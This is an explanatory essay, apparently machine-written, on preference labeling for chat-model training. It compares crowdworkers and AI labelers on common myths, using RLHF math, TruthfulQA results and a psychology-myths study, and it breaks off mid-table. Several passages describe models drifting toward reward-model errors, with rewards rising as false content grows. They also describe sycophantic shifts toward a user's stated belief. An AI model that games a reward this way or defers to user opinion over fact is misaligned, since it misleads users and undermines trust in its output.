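# Common myths in AI training labels: AI labelers compared with crowdworkers

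## How people and AI models label answers, and what counts as a common myth

Companies that build chat models train them partly on comparisons, in which a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. For years most labelers were crowdworkers, people without special expertise whom companies recruit online and pay to label data. Language models now do much of this work. Suppose a user writes that we use only 10% of our brains and asks how to unlock the rest. One answer agrees, explains the idea fluently and offers five exercises. The other correctly says that people use practically the whole brain, and suggests ordinary ways to improve concentration. A labeler who believes the 10% story would find the first answer friendlier and more accurate, and would mistake the correction for an error.

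### From one choice to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers a labeler preferred. The standard way to train on such labels from people is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers can yield 36 preference labels, one for each pair. The researchers used these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model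 scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The step from choices to scores rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain for statisticians. Write $a$ for the score of the answer the labeler chose and $b$ for the score of the one the labeler rejected. The probability of that choice is

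$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include truth, so if labelers keep choosing the answer that agrees with the 10% claim, its score rises. Labels matter just as much in direct preference optimization, which many newer pipelines use. This method skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

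In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies labels that people would provide in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They took prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and had a model write two answers to each. They then gave a "feedback model" the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing between them. The label was the pair of probabilities that the feedback model gave to A and B, so it recorded how close the choice was. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

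The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One of them was an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In a variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. This pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100% for every pair, and the results improved when the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60%.

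The AI labeler in this first version would not have seen the brain question. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness, 182,831 of them. An ordinary question about the brain falls under helpfulness, for which they kept 135,296 human comparisons. AI labelers have since been used for helpfulness too. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) lists four open preference datasets. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 mixture for truthfulness and honesty, among other things. The other two datasets contain human preferences and have 7,000 and 22,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a more recent open model, describes preference pairs that were also judged by AI, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) puts their number at 125,000.

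Price explains much of the shift from human to AI labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives 2026 prices of about a dollar or more for one human preference label and less than a cent for one from a leading model. Lambert adds that companies still use human data and treat it as an advantage over their rivals.

The written instructions have changed too. Anthropic has replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that gives reasons, and it reports that Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Other developers write a rubric, a weighted checklist for one prompt. Lambert reprints instructions for writing rubrics for science questions, in which the rubric writer receives a reference answer along with the question. For the brain question, such a rubric could list rejecting the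 10% figure as essential and subtract points for repeating it. The AI labeler then only has to check whether the response rejects or repeats the figure. A general principle such as "Is the answer truthful?" helps far less because it doesn't identify the true answer.

### What a labeler has to go on

Crowdworkers often spend about a minute on each judgment. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took an average of 56 to 57 seconds per pair, excluding long pauses. Harder material takes longer. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Commercial raters may officially have more time. One rater of Google's models told the Guardian that the time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which the rater had to read, fact-check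 and rate responses of around 500 words (report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, 2025).

People who label answers are rarely hired for their knowledge of the subject. OpenAI screened its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors on how well they recognized sensitive text, how closely they agreed with the researchers' rankings, and how well they answered delicate prompts. None of these criteria tested general knowledge. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* cited a TechCrunch report that Google had told an outsourcing firm to stop letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise.

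Crowdworkers often aren't expected to look up the answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. About 20 people supplied some 80% of the data at one stage, or 4% each on average, so one person's mistaken belief could affect a noticeable share of the labels. In an experiment on misconceptions, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked crowdworkers not to check outside sources at all.

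Even a crowdworker who knows the facts may have instructions that favour the wrong answer. For the training labels, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. They put truthfulness first only for the final evaluations, whose instructions include an example similar to the brain case, in which a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail and a good answer refutes the premise. Under the training instructions, a contractor who knew the facts about the brain could still have rewarded the five exercises.

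An AI labeler relies on its prompt, the two answers and what it learned in training. Its training text covers far more than any crowdworker has read, with both myths and debunkings. Some AI labelers can also search the web. The distinction between human and AI labelers is not always clear. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators could use a search engine and many leading chat models, and for some pairs they read a model's verification before deciding. A "human" label from such a pipeline may therefore reflect an AI model's output.

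Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. This seems fair for most questions of quality, but it is a poor guide to popular falsehoods, because people who share a false belief make the same mistake, and collecting more of their labels does not cancel it.

### What counts as a common myth

A common myth is a false statement that many people believe and that good evidence refutes. How many people must believe it is a matter of judgement, and the number who do varies by country and decade, but the 10% claim is a common myth by any reasonable standard.

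A slip is a false answer that doesn't reflect a popular false belief. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a user asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, which the annotator preferred. Choosing Zuma would have been a slip, because the error would have come from outdated knowledge rather than a widespread false theory.

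Questions of taste have no false answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, and gives two poems about an optimistic goldfish as an example. One of the poems mentions the goldfish's three-second memory, which is a common myth. Someone who prefers that poem for its rhythm has not made a factual mistake, but the same claim would count as an error in an answer about keeping fish.

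A question is disputed when the evidence has not settled it or when the disagreement concerns values. Loud disagreement alone does not make a question disputed, since plenty of people will argue that we use only 10% of our brains. The annotators of *Skywork-Reward-V2* made a similar distinction in practice. Their pairs carried tags for objectivity and controversy, and they prioritized objective pairs with little controversy, so the brain question would have had high priority.

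How much a labeler's opinion should count depends on the labeler's role. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators can play three roles. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about something, such as whether a claim is true, or act as an authority whose decisions count because its members represent the public. The 3,603 annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) came close to this last role, since they labeled by their own opinion in five countries, with no external rubric.

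If most of a representative group wants warmer answers, that is a reason to make the answers warmer, but most of the group believing that people use only 10% of their brains would not make it true. Coyne therefore treats factual accuracy as a question of evidence, and labels are good evidence only if the labelers are reliable. Voting can make labels less accurate when labelers believe the same myth. Suppose three labelers judge independently and the majority decides. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If a popular myth lowers each labeler's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

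An AI labeler can't be said to represent the public, but it doesn't need to on factual questions. According to Coyne, it applies a principle by drawing on evidence in the text it learned from, so the relevant question is how reliable that evidence is. However, a single preference label can mix a preference with a factual judgment. A crowdworker who picks the answer with the five exercises may be expressing both a legitimate wish for a friendly tone and a false belief about neurology. Coyne proposes collecting a separate judgment on each quality, which costs more.

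### Four cases for one item

Researchers need an answer key, a list of verdicts they treat as correct, to count a label as wrong. Keys differ in their basis. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, but the key in that comparison was the researchers' own choices, which covered helpfulness and tone as well as fact. A key for myths should rest on scientific or historical evidence. It also has to specify the exact wording of each claim, because a labeler who thinks the 10% claim is about a single instant is answering a different question.

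Given a sound key, one item on which a crowdworker and an AI labeler both choose can turn out in four ways.

| Crowdworker | AI labeler | Effect of replacing the crowdworker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error before or after |
| Wrong | Right | Removed error |
| Right | Wrong | New error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kept error |

Replacing crowdworkers with an AI labeler lowers the overall error rate whenever it removes more errors than it adds, but the overall rate does not show how many errors were removed or added. Suppose crowdworkers mislabel 30 of 100 myths and the AI labeler mislabels 10. If the AI labeler's 10 errors are all among the crowdworkers' 30, the replacement removes 20 errors and adds none. If the two sets of errors do not overlap, it removes all 30 and adds 10 new ones. The error rate drops by 20 points in both cases. Studies that test people and models on different items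 can measure both error rates, but measuring the overlap requires giving both labelers the same items and reporting the results item by item.

A faulty answer key does more damage here than it would to a simple average. If the person who wrote the key believes the 10% story, every verdict on that item is reversed. A crowdworker who shares the belief is marked right, and an AI labeler that chooses the correction is marked as making a new error. If an AI model wrote the key and a similar model does the labeling, the count misses the mistakes they share.

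A label also records which answer the labeler chose, but not why. Strictly, a myth error is a label that favours an answer because the answer agrees with a common myth, and a wrong choice can have other causes. *Olmo 3* reports that the chosen answer was the longer one in much of its unfiltered preference data. If the answer with the five exercises is longer than the correction, a labeler may pick it for its length while knowing that the premise is false. To separate the two causes, researchers need to run an experiment that holds length and style fixed, or ask labelers separately what they believe.

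Errors that both crowdworkers and AI models accept are the hardest to catch. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same conditions, the ten protect no better than one. Similarly, if a company has an AI model check its crowdworkers' labels and sends only the disagreements to an expert, it gets no warning about a myth that both accept.

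## Why labelers hold myths, and what their beliefs do to the reward

Whether crowdworkers and AI labelers accept the same myths depends partly on how they came to believe them. People hear false claims repeatedly, rely on childhood intuitions, and sometimes learn the claims from teachers. A language model learns from text that contains both the claims and their refutations, and its developers then train it further, often on somebody's labels.

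### Repetition, intuition and schooling

Repetition makes a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical test, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then later rate the truth of those statements along with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones, after a correction for small studies that report large effects. At that size, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

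Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition made claims seem truer even when participants had the relevant knowledge or an incentive to be accurate. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence that the effect can last a month. Someone who has heard the 10% story since childhood has heard it far more often than laboratory participants encounter a claim, though these experiments do not measure the effect of decades of exposure. Labeling can add to the exposure, since a crowdworker may read the same false claim in several fluent answers. Explicit warnings seem to help, since marking a claim as "false" removed the effect, though marking it as "disputed" did little.

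Other false beliefs need less repetition because they fit the way the world looks. Preschoolers tend to say that moving objects are alive and that living things that stay still are not. According to *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, undergraduates make the same mistakes when they have to answer quickly. Scientific training seems to add a correct theory without erasing the intuitive one. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* describes educated adults who take longer to confirm that air is made of matter than that rocks are, and expert biologists who, under time pressure, fall back on the idea that plants are not alive. A crowdworker who has a minute per comparison probably has more time than these experiments allowed, but must read two whole answers in that minute. Hiring experts would not fully solve the problem if they were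 also rushed.

Teachers pass on some myths in good faith. *From neuromyths to neuroscience literacy* traces false beliefs about the brain to popular media, commercial programmes and informal training courses, where teachers meet research in simplified form. Many of these beliefs contain some truth. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* points out that the two halves of the brain do specialise to a degree, but it doesn't follow that a pupil should train the "weaker" half. The belief that people learn best in their own "learning style" may come from personal experience. *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* suggests that people notice how they like to take in information and assume that they also learn better that way. A labeler who learned such a claim on a training course may feel especially qualified to mark down a response that corrects it.

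### What a model takes from its text

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this objective favours probable text over correct text. Suppose 70 of every 100 passages about the 10% claim repeat it and 30 refute it. If the model has to continue one of these passages with no clue about who wrote it, its best prediction is that the passage will repeat the myth.

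A labeling prompt that asks for the more accurate of two answers resembles the writing of fact-checkers and science journalists, who mostly refute myths. The model can therefore reject a myth that appears more often in the training text than its refutations do. By this reasoning, the most dangerous myths are the ones that careful-sounding text also repeats, because then the request for accuracy doesn't lead the model to a refutation.

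In later training, developers can reward a model for correcting myths, but if their labels come from people who believe a myth, training can push the model back towards it. Labels from another AI model carry that model's mistakes. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that these mistakes can grow as each model trains the next.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) tested how the popularity of answers affects whether models choose the correct one. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took 12,210 questions from four datasets, had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers to each, and scored every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views over ten years. Then they built several versions of each question, with the same correct answer and different wrong ones. The baseline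 version had three random wrong options. A "popular trap" version used the three most popular wrong options, all more popular than the correct answer, and a reverse version made the correct answer the most popular of the four.

The study's headline figure, that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the trap, comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one dataset. It counts choices of the two most popular options, and the baseline was 50%. The model got 69% of the trap questions wrong, and if it had spread those errors evenly over the three wrong options, only 46% of its choices would have landed on the top two. Popularity clearly affected which wrong answers the model chose, but it did not make the model wrong more often. Accuracy was 31.2% with random wrong options and 31.1% in the trap.

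To test whether the models chose popular wrong answers even when they knew the right ones, the researchers first asked five of the models the questions without any options. In the trap, these models then chose correctly on only 52% of the items they had just answered correctly, though some of that loss could come from the multiple-choice format itself. The researchers also stress that 99.8% of the remaining errors went to an option more popular than the truth, but every wrong option in the trap is more popular by design. Across all 22 models, about 29% of trap errors were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version, which is not far above the 25% that blind guessing among four options would produce.

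Warning the models that popular options might be wrong, or asking them to reason step by step, raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. This suggests that labeling instructions that only ask for accuracy may not help much. The evidence on stronger models is weaker because the published figures cannot all be right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly chose the correct answer in 58.7% of trap questions and one of the two most popular options in 50.5%. Both of those options are always wrong in trap questions, so the two figures should not add up to more than 100%.

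Page views also measure how famous a name is, not how many people believe a claim. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. This was a slip rather than a common myth, and famous myths, unlike this slip, often have famous refutations. The study supports the idea that familiarity can lead a model to give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one, but it doesn't measure how often AI labelers accept myths.

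### Are people noisy and AI models biased?

Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the difference between human and AI labels with two equations:

$$R_{\text{human}} = R^{*} + \varepsilon, \qquad R_{\text{AI}} = R^{*} + \delta.$$

Here $R^{*}$ is the true quality of an answer. The human error $\varepsilon$ is random noise with an average of zero, so it shrinks as labels accumulate, and four times as many labels halve its typical size. The AI error $\delta$ depends on the answer and stays the same no matter how many labels a developer collects.

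The equation for human labelers does not hold when many of them believe the same myth. Their shared errors do not average to zero, so the equation needs its own $\delta$. A crowdworker who believes a conspiracy theory would produce the same error as the AI evaluator in Srivastava and Aggarwal's example, which rewards agreement with the theory.

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives the same rule of thumb as Lambert, calling human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback the reverse. Patel's table describes human judgments as inconsistent but diverse. That diversity doesn't help much when people of many backgrounds have heard the same myth.

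Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula that applies to both kinds of labeler. When $k$ labelers each give an estimate and a researcher averages them, the expected squared error is

$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}.$$

The bias $\mu$ is the labelers' average error, $V$ is the variance of a single estimate around that average, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the labelers' remaining errors. Adding labelers shrinks only the last term. If 60% of crowdworkers choose the myth on a question, and the myth is scored as 1 and the correction as 0, the squared bias is 0.36 and the variance is 0.24. Averaging five independent labels reduces the variance to about 0.05, but the squared bias stays at 0.36 however many labels are added.

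The researchers also measured human bias, though on a question of opinion. They asked people to estimate what share of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. People's estimates were systematically too low. The language models in the main comparison had less bias and much less variance, and a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct human labels. The task did not test myths, but the result is evidence against assuming that people generally have low bias.

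AI labels are not perfectly consistent either. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) notes that GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer, while ChatGPT tended to prefer the second. If a developer shuffles the order, this preference acts as noise and moves the share of labels for each answer towards 50%. Shuffling does not remove a preference for longer answers, which remains a bias. Both kinds of labeler therefore have noise and bias, in amounts that vary by question.

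### From shares of labels to scores

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate an answer's lead in score from the share of labels it wins. Let $d$ be the score of the answer that repeats the myth minus the score of the correction. Under the formula, a labeler chooses the myth with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels favours the myth. Training looks for the $d$ that makes the recorded labels most probable, so it maximises their average log-likelihood:

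$$L(d) = p\ln P + (1-p)\ln(1-P).$$

The slope of this function is $p-P$. As long as the model predicts fewer choices of the myth than labelers made, the slope is positive and raising $d$ improves the fit. The best fit comes where $P=p$, and solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

If labelers split evenly, the two answers get the same score. If any majority favors the myth, its answer scores higher, and collecting more labels with the same split doesn't change the gap between the scores.

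In an invented example, a company replaces crowdworkers with an AI labeler on 100 myth questions. The crowdworkers choose the myth 30% of the time on 60 questions and 60% of the time on the other 40. The AI labeler chooses it 2% of the time on 90 questions and 98% of the time on the other 10.

| Labeler | Questions | Labels for the myth | Fitted gap $d$ | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
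| Crowdworkers | 60 | 30% | −0.85 | Correction |
| Crowdworkers | 40 | 60% | 0.41 | Myth |
| AI labeler | 90 | 2% | −3.89 | Correction |
| AI labeler | 10 | 98% | 3.89 | Myth |

A single crowdworker label is wrong 42% of the time, and a single AI label 11.6% of the time. To improve the human labels, the company could take a majority vote of five independent workers. This cuts the error rate from 30% to 16% on the 60 questions where most workers don't believe the myth, but raises it from 60% to 68% on the 40 popular myths. The overall error rate falls to 37%, but with ever larger panels it would approach 40%, because the majority would almost always be right on the 60 questions and wrong on the 40 myths.

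The fitted reward is higher for the wrong answer on 40 questions with crowdworkers and on 10 with the AI labeler. The number of errors the replacement removes depends on how many of those 10 questions are also among the crowdworkers' 40. If all 10 are, the company removes 30 errors, keeps 10 and adds none. If only four are, it removes 36, keeps four and adds six. The expected overlap would be four if the AI labeler's errors were unrelated to popular belief, since the crowdworkers' errors cover 40% of the questions. The overlap would probably be larger for a model that learned its myths from text by people who believe them. A model that picks a wrong name because the name is famous could add new errors.

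When both labelers accept a myth, switching from crowdworkers to the AI labeler increases the myth's reward lead over the correction from 0.41 to 3.89. A correction that earns one extra point for clear writing would still beat the myth with the crowdworkers' labels, but would lose by almost three points with the AI labels. A 60 to 40 vote can also alert a developer to a problem, while 98% agreement looks like a reliable label. If the company discarded pairs with divided votes, it would remove many of the crowdworkers' errors but keep all 10 of the AI labeler's.

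Even a small gap can do harm. Developers usually penalise a chat model for moving too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. If $\tau$ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result for a gap of $d$ multiplies the original odds of the myth over the correction by $e^{d/\tau}$. With $\tau=1$, the crowdworkers' gap multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the AI labeler's by 49. With a weaker penalty of $\tau=0.1$, even the crowdworkers' gap multiplies them by about 58. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, would choose the myth at either gap if the two answers were otherwise equal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, makes the general point that optimization steers a model toward answers the reward model overrates, so a small average error can do disproportionate damage.

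The labeler can also miss an error. *HRLAIF* (2024), an early attempt to improve AI feedback, reports that AI labelers could not check every detail of an answer. During long training runs, the reward kept rising while benchmark performance fell, and false content in the answers could increase. Whether a labeler misses an error or believes it, the reward model gets no training signal to penalise it.

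The example makes an important simplification by fitting each question separately. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every question and may learn a general habit, such as rewarding answers that correct the user. If it couldn't tell the 100 topics apart, it would fit the average share. The gap would then be −0.32 with crowdworkers and −2.03 with the AI labeler, and the correction would get the higher reward on every question. If most labels overall had favoured the myth, the same pooling would have penalised corrections everywhere, including on topics where labelers knew the facts. A real reward model falls somewhere between fitting each question separately and pooling them all, so counting wrong labels cannot fully predict its errors.

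### Would AI labels filter out common human errors?

Some researchers think developers should keep certain human preferences out of AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating human preferences as the basic target of training. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) goes further and proposes a fixed minimum standard for every model. Under this proposal, the objective is competence, pursued within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Cultural differences may shape a model's language, conventions and advice on real conflicts of values, but not the facts it states.

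On questions of fact, Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate AI but, when choosing between two answers, reward the one that feels right given what they already believe. Public misconceptions are also systematic. People in rich countries, for example, underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. Training on people's choices would reproduce these errors, and a chatbot that repeats them would strengthen them through the illusory truth effect. In their view, professional annotators do not solve the problem, because people outside their field of expertise judge by fluency, confidence and length.

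One objection is that majority preferences have democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan reply, much as Coyne would, that a majority can be wrong about facts. Another objection is that the standard reflects one culture's values. They accept that it comes from a tradition but argue that accuracy, unlike opinions about gender roles, can be tested externally. This reply is convincing for the 10% claim but less complete for claims whose answer key is open to dispute, because somebody has to write the test. Their answer is to publish the standard in numbered versions and let outsiders challenge it. A third objection is commercial, that users will choose a chatbot that agrees with them. Kazeev and Phan respond that AI companies already treat such agreement as a defect, though this doesn't show that customers do.

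Replacing crowdworkers with an AI labeler would carry out only part of this proposal. In the invented example, the AI labeler stops between 30 and 36 popular errors from reaching the reward model, which is a large gain, but it passes on the remaining errors with a much larger gap and may add some that most crowdworkers would have rejected. Kazeev and Phan regard written principles for AI feedback as an early step, but they want developers to test accuracy against outside benchmarks and forecasting results. Approval from an AI labeler or a crowdworker is not an outside benchmark.

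The way developers choose an AI labeler can even work against the proposal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes AI labels as a stand-in for human choices and discusses how closely the two match. In the example, a labeler that always chose the correction would agree with 58% of individual crowdworker labels. One that sided with the crowdworkers' majority on every question, including all 40 popular myths, would agree with 66%. A developer who chose by agreement would therefore pick the labeler that believes the myths. Against a sound answer key, the truthful labeler would score 100% and the other 60%.

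## True-or-false myth tests given to people and to models

The best-known answer key for popular falsehoods is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. Each question comes with a set of true answers, a set of false answers and a source, often a Wikipedia page. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and "seven years of bad luck" counts as false. Another asks what percentage of the brain people typically use. A hedged answer of "around 10%" scores 0.2 out of 1, which also counts as false.

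### Early models and one person with a search engine

The researchers wrote the questions with the largest version of GPT-3 in mind. They drafted questions, tried them on GPT-3 and threw out the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them. GPT-3 therefore scored low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions.

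In the main test, models answered each question in one sentence, and the researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. "I have no comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The best result, 58% truthful answers, depended heavily on this rule. It came from giving GPT-3 a prompt about a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless completely certain. Only 21% of the answers with this prompt were both true and informative, and 42% were informative but false. In a multiple-choice version, which is closer to a labeler's job, the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the true and false answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

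Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in one open family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This pattern is expected from training on next-word prediction, because a larger model reproduces its training text, including superstitions, more accurately.

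Another possible explanation is that the questions were awkward. *TruthfulQA* tested this with control questions, made by changing one to three words in the originals. GPT-3 wrongly answered China to "Where did fortune cookies originate?" but correctly answered the United States when the question was about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on the controls in every family. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size on the myth questions, although the researchers had not used those models to select questions. Together, these results are good evidence that early models picked up myths from their training text. But GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J had not been trained on preference labels, so their scores are a poor guide to the chat models that developers use as labelers.

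The 94% human score on TruthfulQA came from one person. Lin and colleagues recruited an outside researcher to answer 250 randomly chosen questions, suggested two minutes for each, allowed internet access, and marked 6% of the answers as false. The score is a reasonable estimate of how well a careful person with a search engine can do, but it is almost no evidence of how well crowdworkers would do, especially those whom Sharma, Tong and colleagues told not to check outside sources.

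A second outside researcher did a task closer to labeling, reading one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions and choosing the true one. The researcher disagreed with the answer key on 7% of the questions. Lin and colleagues suspected that about half of these were real disagreements and the rest were hasty mistakes. They later reworded 43 questions and estimated that people who had read the instructions would dispute 2% to 6% of the verdicts. A gap of a few points between two labelers on TruthfulQA could therefore come entirely from disputable answers in the key.

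### TruthfulQA scores since 2021

Larger models now tend to score higher on TruthfulQA, even before developers train them to be assistants. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version that offers one true and one false answer to each question, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was "likely close to a human baseline", though nobody had measured people on this version. Chat models also do much better than untuned models of similar general ability. The creators attribute this to later training that targets truthfulness, so a model trained on text full of myths won't necessarily repeat them.

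High scores on the multiple-choice versions need careful interpretation because a test-taker can find many of the right answers without knowing anything about the subject. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was usually correct. The creators replied that nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer lists, which suggests that the extra options had not been helping them. But blind guessing gets half of the two-option questions right and only about a fifth of the others, which weakens the comparison.

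The two-option version has its own flaw, which is that true answers can often be identified without the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations and hedges, but did not show it the questions. It told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Most of this came from negation, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen. They also cite another team's small language model, which reached 83% after training on the answers alone.

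Namjoo and colleagues then tested what a classifier learns from such data. They built 131 new pairs on similar misconceptions, in which the false answer contained the negations and hedges and the true answer was a plain positive statement. They trained classifiers on the TruthfulQA answers, using the internal representations of nine language models. On the new pairs, several scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 27%, which rose to 45% after training on a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs. A reward model is also a kind of classifier built on a language model. If most of the corrections in its training data begin with "No", it could learn to reward the "No" rather than the correction.

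A chat model that answers TruthfulQA from a prompt has not necessarily learned these tricks, but its training text may include the questions, which have been public since 2021. At most, one can conclude that leading models now reject most of these particular myths. They could make more errors on myths that fewer people have written about.

Smaller models still make many mistakes. *TriEval* (2026) tested several of them on 30 TruthfulQA questions. Llama 3 8B answered 40% correctly, Mistral 7B 63%, and the best model 83%. With so few questions, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more, but the spread matters to developers considering a small labeler to save money. The questions the models missed most often were about deeply embedded cultural myths. Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations where the test required a single letter, so its score doesn't measure how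 well it recognizes myths.

Newer and larger models did well on the ten questions in *MRI-Eval* (2026) about misconceptions in magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten right, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine, and Llama 3.3 70B got eight. These are specialists' misconceptions that most crowdworkers have never heard of, and ten questions are too few to estimate an error rate. But the four models that made mistakes all missed the same question, even though they came from different companies. AI labelers may also share errors on common myths.

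### Fifty psychology myths

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) makes the most direct comparison on claims that ordinary people believe. Its statements come from a 2009 book on 50 great myths of popular psychology. They include the claims that people use only 10% of their brains, that the polygraph accurately detects lies, that handwriting reveals personality and that a positive attitude can stave off cancer. Each model was told to answer "True" or "False" before explaining. The answer key marks every statement false, so each "True" counts as believing a myth.

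Koopman and Zuccon took their human results from data that Elizabeth Meinz and colleagues had collected from 150 psychology students. Junior students believed 63% of the myths and senior students 51%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 believed 8%, Llama 3.3 22% and GPT-4o 24%. Koopman and Zuccon also mention an earlier survey by Adrian Furnham and David Hughes, in which 829 people believed 43% of the myths on average. That survey was larger and not limited to students, so it is arguably the better comparison. Using it reduces GPT-4o's lead over people from at least 27 points to 19, which is still substantial.

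The researchers then varied the prompts, in one variation putting "I'm very sceptical of" or "I truly believe" before the statement. The models generally marked the fewest myths as true with the sceptical wording and the most with "I truly believe". A user's stated opinion could sway an AI labeler's answers in the same way.

In another variation, the researchers gave the models one passage found by keyword search in a large collection of web text. In the last, they gave the models a background passage, written by a language model, that either refuted or defended the myth. The table shows the share of myths each model marked as true when the user expressed no opinion.

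| Model | Statement alone | With a web passage | With a refutation | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10% | 0% | 51% |
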